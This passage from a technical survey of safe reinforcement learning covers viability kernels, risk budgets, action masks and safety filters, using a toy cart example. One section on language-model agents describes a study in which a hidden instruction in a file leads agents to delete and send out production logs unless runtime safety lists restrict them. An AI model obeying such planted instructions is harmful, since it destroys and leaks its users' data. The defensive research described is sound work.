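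Random transitions affect the restricted problem in two ways, and only one of them depends on the size of the probabilities. Suppose the table is slippery, as in the earlier example, and a moving cart skids one extra cell with probability q. The reward is still the new speed. The viable set now has only 24 pairs, and the cart can't go faster than speed 1 if it starts at rest. From (4, 0), the best policy moves at speed 1 for two steps, and for a third step if the cart has not skidded. The expected return is

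1 + 0.9 + 0.81 (1 − q)².

| Probability of a skid | Best safe return from (4, 0) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.56 |
| One in a million | 2.71 |
| 0 | 3.61 |

The return rises smoothly as skids become rarer and then jumps by 0.90 when they become impossible. The rise is smooth because the average in the Bellman equation changes gradually with q, and the jump occurs because even the rarest skid rules out the same actions as a common one. Oh and colleagues see this combination as an advantage because the agent optimises its average performance under a strict guarantee of safety. For the cart, it also means that adding a one-in-a-million skid to the model cuts the return by a quarter.

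In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the opponent chooses disturbances that minimise the return as well. Under this rule, the slippery cart's value in (4, 0) would be 1.90, calculated as if the cart skidded at every step.

### Has the constraint only moved?

The problem is unconstrained in the standard sense, even if one regards the constraint as hidden in the choice of states and actions. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe distinguish a problem's explicit constraints from its *implicit constraint*, which is that the solution must lie in the problem's domain. They call a problem unconstrained if it has no explicit constraints. For example, minimising x log x is an unconstrained problem, although the function is defined only for positive x.

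The restricted problem is unconstrained in this sense, but so is any constrained problem once its domain is redefined to include only the policies that satisfy the constraints. This reduction is more useful because it defines the domain by listing the actions available in each state. MDPs already allow the available actions to differ from state to state, so existing theory and algorithms apply unchanged, which is usually not true for an arbitrary set of permitted policies.

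Castellano and colleagues instead put the constraint into the reward by adding log(1 − D) at each step, where D is the damage signal. This term is 0 for a safe transition and −∞ for a harmful one. Any policy with a positive probability of causing damage then has a value of −∞, so maximising the new sum solves the original problem. But the contraction argument above no longer applies, because it needs bounded rewards.

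Castellano and colleagues therefore split the value of a state-action pair into the ordinary return and a *barrier function*, which is the expected sum of the logarithms. The optimal barrier function is 0 for a pair if some policy can avoid all damage afterward, and −∞ otherwise. If damage means entering the failure set, the pairs where this function is 0 are exactly the viable set. The barrier function does not depend on the reward, so the agent can learn it separately from the return.

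Restricting the problem to the viable set shifts the difficulty to finding that set, and Massiani and colleagues concede that engineers rarely know the viability kernel accurately. For the cart, the elimination and the Bellman equation each took three rounds, so finding the set took about as much work as solving the task. For a robot with many joints, finding the set can be much harder than solving the task.

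Castellano and colleagues argue that finding safe actions is in principle easier than finding the best one, because an action is either safe or unsafe. Under a zero-risk constraint, one observed failure rules out an action, while comparing two average returns can take many observations. This argument works best for problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the agent can tolerate the failures it learns from.

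The viable set does not depend on the reward or the discount factor, so the main gain comes from reusing it. Oh and colleagues note that one safety mechanism works for any number of tasks as long as the transitions and the failure set stay the same. An engineer who has found the cart's 33 viable pairs can give the cart a new task without another safety analysis.

Suppose the cart now earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends with it standing two cells from the edge. It speeds up, holds, brakes, and then stays there. The first reward comes in the third step, and the return is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.10. An unrestricted agent would do the same, so the safety restriction does not lower the return on this task.

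An agent restricted to the viable set also doesn't need to look ahead to be safe. It cannot fail even with γ = 0, when it maximizes only the next reward and always picks the fastest available action. In the original problem, this would send the cart over the edge. In the restricted problem, the cart moves from (4, 0) at speeds 1, 2, 1 and 0, as before, and stops in time. This plan happens to be optimal for γ = 0.9 too, but in general a short-sighted agent may earn less over time.

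With only one task, these savings matter less, and an engineer may prefer a method that handles the task and safety together. The restriction still lets the engineer use ordinary algorithms with their usual convergence guarantees, and it keeps the agent safe while it learns.

### The conditions behind the argument

The proof depends on six conditions besides bounded rewards, a discount factor below one and the existence of best actions. Those three concern only the values and the optimal policy, so an agent that takes only viable actions is safe even without them.

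| Condition | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| Zero risk | The constraint splits into a separate condition for each step only if no failure is acceptable. |
| An observed Markov state | The agent has to know which state it is in to know which actions are viable. |
| A non-empty kernel | Otherwise no state has a safe policy. |
| A start inside the kernel | No policy is safe from an unviable state. |
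| Fixed dynamics | The viable set has to remain correct while the agent uses it. |
| A known set | The agent can follow only the restrictions it has. |

Oh and colleagues list most of these among their assumptions. They require a non-empty safe set, training episodes that all start inside it, and transitions and rewards that don't change over time. Instead of assuming that the set is known, they assume a perfect safety filter, which replaces exactly those actions that would lead out of the kernel.

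An agent that cannot observe the full state may have to be far more cautious. Suppose the cart can observe only its distance from the edge. At every distance, braking is the only action that is viable at all viable speeds. An agent that must be safe at all of these speeds therefore always brakes, and from (4, 0) it never moves. Memory can solve this problem, because an agent that knows it started at rest and remembers its actions can work out its speed. Its choices then depend on its history as well as its current observation, so the state of the decision problem has to include what it remembers.

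If the kernel is empty, the restricted problem has no states, and an engineer has to change the machine, its surroundings or the safety requirement. Massiani and colleagues suggest a bounded-risk constraint for this case. If the kernel is not empty but the machine starts outside it, the problem is more local, because the same machine may be safe if it starts elsewhere.

The dynamics can change after the engineer has computed the set. The cart's best plan on a dry table includes speeding up in (3, 1). If someone then spills oil on the table, this action can take the cart three cells forward to (0, 2), from which it falls. The agent has taken only allowed actions, but the engineer computed which actions to allow for a dry table. If the engineer foresees that the surface may change, and the agent can observe the surface, the engineer can include it in the state. The elimination then also accounts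 for the possibility that a dry table becomes slippery during the ride.

If the supposedly known set leaves out some viable pairs but is still a control constraint, the agent stays safe but may lose some return. For example, limiting a cart that starts at rest to speed 1 gives it a return of 3.44 from (4, 0) instead of 3.61. If the set includes an unviable pair, an agent that maximises its return may seek out that pair. The cart would speed up in (2, 1) if the set allowed it to and did not restrict it afterwards, because that is how it gets a return of 5.71.

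A set that changes while the agent learns the task also undermines the convergence proof. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* examines a related case, where an agent learns the task and safety together. The method caps the value of continuing the task at a safety value, which measures how well the current policy keeps away from failure. If the safety value is fixed, the update is a contraction with factor γ.

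During learning, however, the safety value depends on the current policy, and the policy depends on the estimated values. When two actions are almost equally good, a small change in the estimates can switch the agent from one to the other, and the safety value may jump. The analysis therefore does not guarantee that the combined update is a contraction. To converge in finite problems, the method updates the safety value on a faster timescale than the task value. A viable set computed in advance avoids this feedback because it depends on neither the agent's policy nor its value estimates.

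## Which safety requirements allow the reduction

The reduction requires a zero-risk constraint, a non-empty kernel, a state that the agent can observe and dynamics that stay fixed. Many real problems violate at least one of these conditions. Adding information to the state sometimes restores the reduction, but other cases require a weaker guarantee.

### A small permitted risk

Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that a bounded-risk constraint leads to a different kind of problem from a zero-risk constraint, even when the bound is small. The system starts in a viable state, where the agent has two actions. The safe action keeps the system there and earns nothing. The risky action leads to failure, which earns a reward of 1 on arrival and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may not exceed 0.01.

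Let θ be the probability that the agent takes the risky action, and suppose that it chooses only once. The reward and the failure both come one step later, so the expected return and the discounted risk both equal 0.1θ. The risk limit allows any θ up to 0.1, so the best policy uses θ = 0.1 and has an expected return of 0.01. Always taking the safe action returns 0, while always taking the risky action returns 0.1 but has ten times the permitted risk. If the agent faces the choice again after every safe action, the best θ is 1/11, but the argument is otherwise the same.

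A list of allowed actions cannot express this limit, because the limit concerns how often the agent takes an action and a list determines only whether the agent may take it. If the list contains only the safe action, the agent loses the return of 0.01. If it contains both actions, the agent may choose any θ, including 1.

One could treat each mixture of the two actions as an action of its own and allow only those with θ up to 0.1. This works for a single choice but not for several. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the system starts in state A or in state B, each with the same two options as before, and the limit applies to the average risk. The policy must then satisfy

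0.5 × 0.1 θ_A + 0.5 × 0.1 θ_B ≤ 0.01, which means θ_A + θ_B ≤ 0.2.

The agent may take the risky action with probability 0.2 in A if it never takes it in B, or the other way round, but it may not take it with probability 0.2 in both. The probability allowed in A depends on what the policy does in B, so separate rules for A and B cannot describe the permitted policies exactly. The condition splits into one rule for each state only when the limit is zero, because both probabilities must then be zero.

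Massiani and colleagues also try to replace the limit with a penalty p for failure. In their example, the penalty arrives one step after the reward, so the agent maximises 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The agent does best by always taking the risk if p is below 10, and by never taking it if p is above 10. θ = 0.1 is among the best choices only when p is exactly 10, but then every θ scores zero. A learning algorithm could therefore return the policy that always fails, the one that never does, or anything in between. A limit of 0.001 or 0.05 would lead to the same penalty, so the penalty does not depend on how much risk the designer allows.

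CMDPs have a property called *strong duality*, which might seem to solve this problem. Take the multiplier method from the start, in which the agent maximises

0.1θ − λ(0.1θ − 0.01).

For each λ, there is a highest score that any θ can reach, and the dual value is the lowest of these highest scores. Here it is 0.01, reached at λ = 1, which corresponds to the penalty of 10. This equals the best return under the constraint, so strong duality holds.

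But strong duality guarantees only that at least one policy solves both problems. Other policies with the same score may break the limit or earn less reward than the limit allows. At λ = 0.99 the agent always takes the risk, at λ = 1.01 it never does, and at λ = 1 the policy θ = 0.1 scores no better than any other. Massiani and colleagues point out that algorithms that adjust the policy and the multiplier together typically assume the solution they find satisfies the constraint.

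A bounded-risk constraint is difficult to reduce to an unconstrained problem because the best policy under it is generally random. In an ordinary MDP, a random policy can be optimal only where several actions tie, and then every mixture of them is equally good. Under a zero-risk constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal, so a large enough penalty can make every unsafe policy strictly worse. Oh and colleagues describe the zero-risk problem as one extreme of the CMDPs, where the risk budget is zero. At the other extreme, the budget is infinite and the problem is an unconstrained MDP. Ordinary algorithms apply at both extremes, but generally not to the budgets between them.

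### When noise leaves no safe state

Sometimes the designer has to accept some risk because no policy avoids it. Suppose that at every step a gust has a 0.001 probability of blowing the cart off the table, wherever it is and whatever it does. The backward elimination then removes every state in the first round, so the kernel is empty. The probability that the cart survives is about 37% over 1,000 steps, about 0.005% over 10,000 steps, and zero over an infinite number of steps.

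This happens in many realistic models. Engineers often describe noise with a normal distribution, which gives disturbances of any size a nonzero probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* assumes unbounded noise and therefore cannot make statements about an infinite future, so it defines viability over a finite horizon. Jang, Park and colleagues likewise observe in *EigenSafe* that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, unless some policy can make the system safe with probability one.

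If the kernel is empty and the horizon is infinite, lowering the required probability of survival to 90% or even 1% doesn't help. With finitely many states and actions, an empty kernel means that the elimination removes every state within some finite number of rounds, N. There is then a constant c > 0 such that, from any state, every policy fails within N steps with probability at least c. The probability of surviving k stretches of N steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

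An agent can therefore survive forever with positive probability only if it can reach a state in the zero-risk kernel. For example, if the cart can roll in one step into a garage where no gust can reach it, it can survive forever with a probability of 99.9%, and the garage is the kernel. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) uses a similar fact in its algorithm. If a controller can keep the system in a set forever with at least a given probability, that set contains a smaller one in which the controller can keep the system forever with certainty.

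When there is no garage, the engineer has to weaken the requirement. A robust kernel keeps the infinite horizon and the lists of allowed actions, but only for disturbances within an assumed bound. Suppose the wind follows a normal distribution and the engineer sets the bound at four standard deviations. The wind has a 0.006% chance of exceeding the bound in a single step, but a 47% chance of exceeding it at least once in 10,000 steps. A bound of five standard deviations reduces the 47% to 0.6%, but may leave a smaller kernel or none.

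*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a finite-horizon requirement, that the system survive for T steps with probability 1 − δ. A system that runs for more than T steps needs a new guarantee. Even if it can always obtain another 99% guarantee for the next 100 steps, these guarantees together ensure only a 37% probability of surviving 10,000 steps.

Because δ is a permitted risk, actions that are each on the list of allowed actions can again violate the requirement together. Suppose a route offers ten shortcuts, each with a 1% risk of failure and a safe detour around it. Before each shortcut, a monitor checks whether some policy could still finish the route with a probability of 99%. It approves all ten, because the agent could always take the detours around the rest. An agent that takes every shortcut fails with a probability of 9.6%.

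A safety requirement can also limit the risk at each time step. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties* (2021) defines a *probabilistic positively invariant set*, in which a system that starts inside is also inside at each later step with probability at least p. With p = 0.95, the system may spend up to 5% of its time outside on average, which is reasonable for a room that may briefly get too warm. This does not help if failure is permanent, because a system can then be inside at step k only if it has never failed before. The requirement would mean surviving forever with probability at least p, which is impossible if the kernel is empty.

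Jang and colleagues give up the division into safe and unsafe states and measure how fast the probability of survival falls. Under a fixed policy and some mild conditions, the probability of surviving t steps is approximately

c × φ(s) × ρᵗ

for large t. The decay factor ρ is the same for all starting states and measures the safety of the policy, while φ(s) measures how safe a state is compared with the others. In a small grid world where each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.6, the survival curves from three starting cells begin differently but eventually fall at the same rate. An engineer can use these numbers to compare policies that will all fail eventually. With ρ = 0.999, the survival probability halves about every 690 steps, and with ρ = 0.99 about every 69. But a decay rate does not tell the engineer which actions to allow.

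| Requirement | What it gives up | Can lists of allowed actions express it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Never fail while disturbances stay within a bound | Safety under larger disturbances | Yes |
| Survive T steps with probability 1 − δ | Safety after step T, and certainty before it | Generally no |
| Survive forever with probability p | Certainty; it also needs a non-empty zero-risk kernel | Generally no |
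| Be inside a set at each step with probability p | A limit on how often a single run leaves the set | Generally no |
| Keep the decay of the survival probability slow | A fixed boundary between safe and unsafe states | No |

### A limit on accumulated damage

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) require that the total damage the agent suffers in a run be at most Δ with probability one. The case Δ = 0 is the zero-damage problem from their other paper.

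We can see what changes with Δ = 1 by adding a rail along the edge of the table. A cart that would have fallen now hits the rail and comes to rest in (0, 0). Each hit causes one unit of damage, and the reward is still the new speed. A cart at rest in (0, 0) that has not yet hit the rail can speed up, earn 1, hit the rail, and stand still from then on.

A policy that considers only position and speed cannot do this. After the hit, the cart is in (0, 0) again, so the policy makes the same choice. If it speeds up there with any positive probability, the cart may hit the rail twice, so the only permitted policy never speeds up there and earns no reward. Castellano and colleagues use a similar example to show that stationary policies are not enough for this kind of constraint.

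They solve this by adding the remaining budget k to the state. The budget starts at Δ and falls by one with each unit of damage, and failure now means suffering damage when k = 0. Avoiding this failure with probability one is a zero-risk constraint, so the reduction applies to the larger problem, whose states are pairs (s, k).

To find the allowed actions, Castellano and colleagues compute a *minimal budget* k*(s, a). This is the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain to stay within the limit afterwards. It satisfies

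k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ].

The equation takes the maximum over possible next states to cover the worst case, and the minimum over next actions because the agent is assumed to then choose the action that needs the smallest budget. The minimal budgets are not the only solution, since adding 1 to all of them gives another. Castellano and colleagues therefore start with zero everywhere and apply the equation repeatedly, which leads to the minimal budgets. The agent may take action a in (s, k) if k*(s, a) is at most k.

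For the cart, the 33 viable pairs have a minimal budget of 0. The other 27 have a minimal budget of 1, because after one hit the cart can rest in (0, 0) forever. A cart that has not hit the rail may therefore take any action, while one that has is limited to the 33 pairs. The larger problem has 36 viable states and 93 viable pairs, compared with 16 and 33 before. In (2, 1), for example, the cart may speed up if k = 1 but not if k = 0. Its best return from (4, 0) rises from 3.61 to 5.71, because it can now follow the plan that used to send it over the edge.

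In *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues (2022) also add the remaining budget to the state. They change the objective so that a run's value is infinitely bad once it has spent the budget, and show that the new problem satisfies a Bellman equation. If training runs start with different budgets, the agent can learn one policy for a range of limits.

With this method, the agent can still exceed the budget while it is learning, because that is how it discovers the bad value. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes changing the initial budget during training, which can reduce such violations. To rule them out from the start, the engineer would have to know the minimal budgets and allow only the actions that the remaining budget covers.

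Adding the damage budget works because the limit applies to each run separately. If the cart only had to average at most one hit per run, one run in ten could have ten hits as long as the others had none. The number of hits so far in a run would then no longer determine what the cart may still do.

### Risk as a budget

For a bounded-risk constraint, the agent can keep track of how much risk it may still take. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pair each state s with a risk level q, the highest permitted probability of ever failing from that point on. The agent chooses a mixture of ordinary actions and also assigns a risk level to each possible next state. Its choice must meet two conditions:

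- The average of the next risk levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No next state gets a risk level below the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there.

This method does not discount the risk, so the two-state example now has a limit of 0.1 on the probability of ever failing. The agent takes the risky action with probability 0.1. It has to assign a risk level of 1 to the failed state, and it assigns 0 to the viable one. The average level is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which meets the limit. If the system is still in the viable state afterwards, the risk level is 0, and the agent may take only the safe action.

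Every memoryless policy in this larger problem satisfies the risk limit, and the best one achieves as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the limit in the original problem. A bounded-risk constraint can therefore be turned into a restriction on actions, but only if the state includes the risk level. The larger problem is harder to solve because the risk level is continuous and each action includes a number for every possible next state.

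This method also requires more knowledge than the zero-risk kernel, because the risk levels depend on the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known. In their experiments, which included grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, they permitted failure probabilities between 0.1% and 5%. The restricted agent stayed within the limit throughout training and outperformed two standard algorithms for constrained problems. It learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent, especially in tasks where the agent had to cross a bridge over lava or walk around it.

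*ProSh* (2025) uses a similar risk budget to limit expected discounted cost when the model is unknown. In this setting, the budgets of the next states match the current budget only approximately, and a policy can keep to its budget only approximately.

*RECREG* (2026) instead divides the permitted risk over time. At step t, the agent may follow its own policy only if a backup policy that took over afterwards would fail with probability below εₜ. If the εₜ add up to at most ε, the whole run fails with probability at most ε. The agent doesn't have to make any extra choices, but the allowance εₜ has to become very small at later steps. If the total is 1% and the allowance halves at each step, the first step gets 0.5% and the tenth about 0.001%.

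### Hidden state and changing dynamics

The cart that could observe only its distance from the edge stayed safe by always braking. In general, an engineer can treat hidden information as a disturbance and compute a robust kernel. This keeps the risk at zero, but may leave the agent with few useful actions.

If the hidden information has only a small influence, the engineer can instead accept some additional risk. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, calculate how much. Two histories may look the same to the agent but lead to different probabilities for the next state. If the absolute differences between these probabilities never add up to more than η, the hidden information raises the upper bound on the risk of failing within T steps by at most Tη/2. With η = 0.02 and T = 10, the increase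 can be as large as 10 percentage points, so even a weak hidden influence can use up a small risk allowance.

Baheri and Wei also look for hidden information in recorded data by testing whether the next state still depends on the previous one when the current state and action are known. In a simulated file system, they removed one relevant fact from the state, and the test detected the omission in four of the seven state-action pairs that had enough data. They note that the test can refute a choice of state but never certify one, because it can miss an influence that goes further back or that the data do not contain.

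The safety requirement determines whether a change in the dynamics matters. Under a zero-risk constraint with finitely many states, a change matters only if it alters which transitions are possible, as the oil spill on the dry table does. An engineer who expects a new transition can include it from the start, but the cart then has to drive as if the table were already slippery.

Under a bounded-risk constraint, a change in transition probabilities matters even if no new transition appears. If skids become more frequent, a policy that stayed within the limit may now exceed it. The bound of Baheri and Wei also covers this case if η is large enough to include the difference between the old and new probabilities.

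### Failure sets that are hard to define

Checking whether the cart has fallen off the table is easy. For a program that writes text, failure might mean giving a harmful answer, and no formula separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Engineers can instead train a classifier on examples and use the answers it rejects as the failure set.

If the classifier rejects some harmless answers as well as all harmful ones, the kernel becomes smaller but stays safe, because a policy that avoids the larger failure set also avoids the true one. If the classifier misses some harmful answers, the kernel may include them, along with states from which the agent can't avoid them. Zero risk then means only that the agent never produces an answer the classifier labels harmful.

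### Language-model agents

Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models and to agents that use one to choose actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025), the state is a point in the model's internal representation of the text, and failure is a harmful response. A trained classifier defines the failure set, which relaxes the condition that this set is known exactly. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) covers failures outside the text, such as an empty bank account or a car crash. It defines the largest safe set over the agent's internal (latent) state. From states in this set, a guardrail can still find an action that preserves safety. This relaxes the condition that the agent observes the full state, because the guarantee depends on whether the internal state contains everything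 relevant to safety.

Baheri and Wei describe the state by a few facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. Failure is a harmful call that nobody can undo. The agent can always halt and hand over to a human, so every state before such a call is viable. They require a risk of at most ε within T steps, rather than zero risk forever. They estimate the transition probabilities from logs, so the bound holds only with a chosen level of confidence. They can still use a list of allowed actions for each state because they require every policy that follows the lists to satisfy the limit. This excludes policies that would stay within the limit by taking a risky action only rarely. In the two-state example, the list would contain only the safe action.

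In their simulated file system, Baheri and Wei tested a scripted agent and six configurations of small open-weights language models, with 150 runs each. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its runs without the restriction, but no agent caused harm in any of the 1,050 runs with it. The lists came from logs that contained no harmful runs, and they worked because the method treats actions untried in a given state as potentially dangerous. A comparison method that took the logged frequencies as exact estimated the risk at zero, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The guarantee holds whichever language model chooses the actions, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the engineer's facts describe and requires a correct list of each call's possible outcomes.

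## Masking unsafe actions or filtering them

Once the viable set is known, an action mask or a safety filter can keep the agent inside it. An *action mask* removes all non-viable actions before the agent chooses. A *safety filter* lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is not viable. A mask requires the full list of viable actions in the current state, while a filter requires only a test for the proposed action and one safe replacement. Both keep the cart on the table, but they affect learning differently.

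### Masks

If there are finitely many actions, the policy gives each of them a probability. The mask sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to one again:

π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), for every a in A_V(s),

where the sum runs over the viable actions b. Suppose the cart is in (1, 1), where it may brake or hold, and the policy gives a probability of 0.1 to braking, 0.3 to holding and 0.6 to speeding up. The mask removes speeding up and divides the other two by 0.4, which gives 0.25 and 0.75. Holding is still three times as likely as braking.

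Some algorithms estimate a value for each state-action pair and update each estimate using the best one in the next state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the mask must apply to this update as well as to the choice of action. Suppose the cart's agent starts with an estimate of 10 for every pair. The mask never lets it hold its speed in (1, 2), so the estimate for that pair stays at 10. If the update for speeding up in (3, 1) takes the best estimate over all actions in (1, 2), it gives 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and more experience never brings this down to the correct 2.90.

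Masking is harder with continuous actions, such as the position of a throttle. The policy is then a probability density, and renormalising it means dividing by the probability of the whole viable set. This is easy to compute for an interval, but an irregular shape in several dimensions usually has no simple formula. Krasowski and colleagues avoid the calculation by shrinking the full range of actions onto the viable range:

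new action = (a − min A) × (width of viable range / width of full range) + min of viable range.

If the throttle runs from −1 to 1 and the viable range is −0.5 to 0.5, a choice of 0.8 becomes 0.4. A choice of 0.4, which was already viable, becomes 0.2.

This method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre and with sides parallel to the axes, so it can exclude many viable actions. If the viable throttle range is −1 to 0.5, the largest interval centred on zero is −0.5 to 0.5, which rules out hard braking. If only hard braking is viable, no centred interval fits. Boxes also fit badly when the limit on one action depends on another. Suppose a car may steer hard or accelerate hard but not both, so the two amounts may add up to at most 1. The viable actions then form a diamond, and the largest centred box inside it covers half of its area. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends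 continuous masks to more flexible shapes and applies them in four benchmark environments.

### Filters

A filter executes the agent's proposed action if it is viable and otherwise replaces it. Common replacements are the action of a backup controller, such as full braking, a viable action picked at random, and the viable action nearest to the proposal, which is called *projection*. These choices lead to different behaviour even when the policy is the same. For the cart in (1, 1), with the probabilities above, the executed actions are distributed as follows.

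| Method | Brake | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Filter with braking as backup | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Filter with a random viable action | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Filter with the nearest viable action | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With continuous actions, projection moves every unsafe action the agent proposes to the boundary of the viable set. Krasowski and colleagues note that the agent then tries boundary actions disproportionately often compared with interior ones. Replacing unsafe actions with random viable ones spreads the trials evenly over the viable set, and masking does not change how the agent explores.

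The methods also differ in how much computation they need at each step. Krasowski and colleagues consider a backup controller the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute all the viable actions. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for discrete actions, and it has to solve an optimisation problem whenever a proposed action is unsafe. *FAITH* (2026) uses a neural network to approximate the solution, but approximation errors can let unsafe actions through.

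### The filtered decision process

The agent does not need to know that a filter exists, because it can treat the filter as part of its environment. Choosing "speed up in (1, 1)" then leads to whatever follows from the action that the filter executes. Oh and colleagues use this view to prove that filtering does not lower the best return the agent can eventually reach.

They write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The filter is *perfect* if it meets two conditions in every state of the viability kernel:

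- It turns every proposal into a viable action.
- It leaves every viable proposal unchanged.

The *filtered MDP* has the kernel as its state space and keeps all the original actions. Its transitions and rewards are those of the executed action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

None of the 48 pairs in the cart's viable states then leads to a fall.

Besides a perfect filter that does not change over time, the theorem needs the conditions already familiar from the restricted problem: a non-empty kernel, a start inside it, and fixed transitions and rewards, with the rewards bounded. For infinite sets of states or actions there are also some technical conditions, for example that the kernel is closed. The theorem then makes three claims:

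1. **Safe learning.** Whatever policies a learning algorithm tries during training, the system never leaves the kernel.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. **Optimality.** Take a policy whose return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible. If it runs through the same filter after training, it is safe, and its return is within ε of that of the best safe policy.

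The first claim follows from the filter's first condition, because the system starts in the kernel and every executed action keeps it there for another step.

For the second claim, the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP, because a fixed filter combined with fixed dynamics gives fixed dynamics. An existing convergence proof therefore applies without changes, as long as the algorithm's own requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, are met. If an algorithm with neural networks has no convergence proof, the filter does not provide one.

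The third claim compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP, the agent maximises over all proposals, and in the restricted problem over the viable actions only. By the filter's first condition, every proposal leads to a viable action. By the second, every viable action is available, because the agent can propose it and the filter leaves it alone. Both maximisations therefore range over the same executed actions:

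max over a in A of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) V(s′) ] = max over b in A_V(s) of [ r(s, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) V(s′) ].

The restricted Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns in the two problems are equal. A policy also visits the same states and earns the same rewards whether we treat the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy. So a policy within ε of the best in one problem is within ε of the best in the other.

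The proof does not depend on which viable actions the filter substitutes. If the agent proposes to speed up when the cart is in (1, 1), the proposal is worth 0.90 if the filter substitutes braking and 1.00 if it substitutes holding. The best value is 1.00 in both cases, because the agent can always propose to hold. Oh and colleagues define φ as a fixed function, but the same argument covers random replacements, since the average value of viable actions cannot exceed the value of the best one.

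The second condition matters for the return but not for safety. A filter that always brakes meets the first condition, but with this filter a cart at rest in (4, 0) never moves and earns a return of 0 instead of 3.61.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed target, and it must avoid four pillars and the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the walls around it.

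They trained the car with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and combined it with two filters. They had already trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, and both filters use it. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe the situation is and switches to the fallback policy when the estimate is too low. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car nearly stops within that time, because a stationary car is safe in these tasks.

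One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, so the agent lost its future rewards. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five training runs, of 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | Close to plain SAC | Highest |
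| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Close to plain SAC | Similar to plain SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | Close to the filtered versions | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower within the budget | Very low within the budget |

With longer training, CPO matched the other methods in Goal, and in Circle it matched plain SAC and the value-based filter. Comparing filtered SAC with plain SAC is more informative than comparing it with CPO, because only the filter differs. CPO is a different algorithm, and its network had 64 neurons per layer, against 256 for SAC.

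Neither filter fully meets the theorem's assumption. The value-based filter can fail both conditions because its network makes errors, which led to violations. The rollout-based filter meets the first condition as long as the simulation matches the car's real behaviour, because it accepts a proposal only after finding a way to stop. But it may reject a viable action because its fallback policy could not then stop the car in time, even though another policy could. The guarantee of safe learning therefore applies to the rollout-based filter, but optimality is guaranteed only among the policies that this filter allows.

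The higher return with the filter in Circle shows that plain SAC had not found the best policy, because an unfiltered car could drive in exactly the same way. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pushes the car towards the walls, and that the filter helped by preventing this unproductive exploration. In Goal, where the shortest path often avoids all obstacles, the filter made little difference to learning speed.

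The violation counts also leave out the training needed to build the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for two million steps, at least 13 times as long as they trained on the task itself. They could do this in a simulator, where failures do no damage. On a physical machine without a simulator, the first filter would have to be obtained another way.

### Many proposals, one executed action

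A filter often executes the same action for different proposals. In (1, 2), for example, the cart brakes whatever the agent proposes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The theorem still holds, because duplicates don't change the maximum in the Bellman equation. An agent that stores a separate value for each pair of state and proposal needs some extra trials to learn that all three proposals are worth 1.00, but it still learns the best policy.

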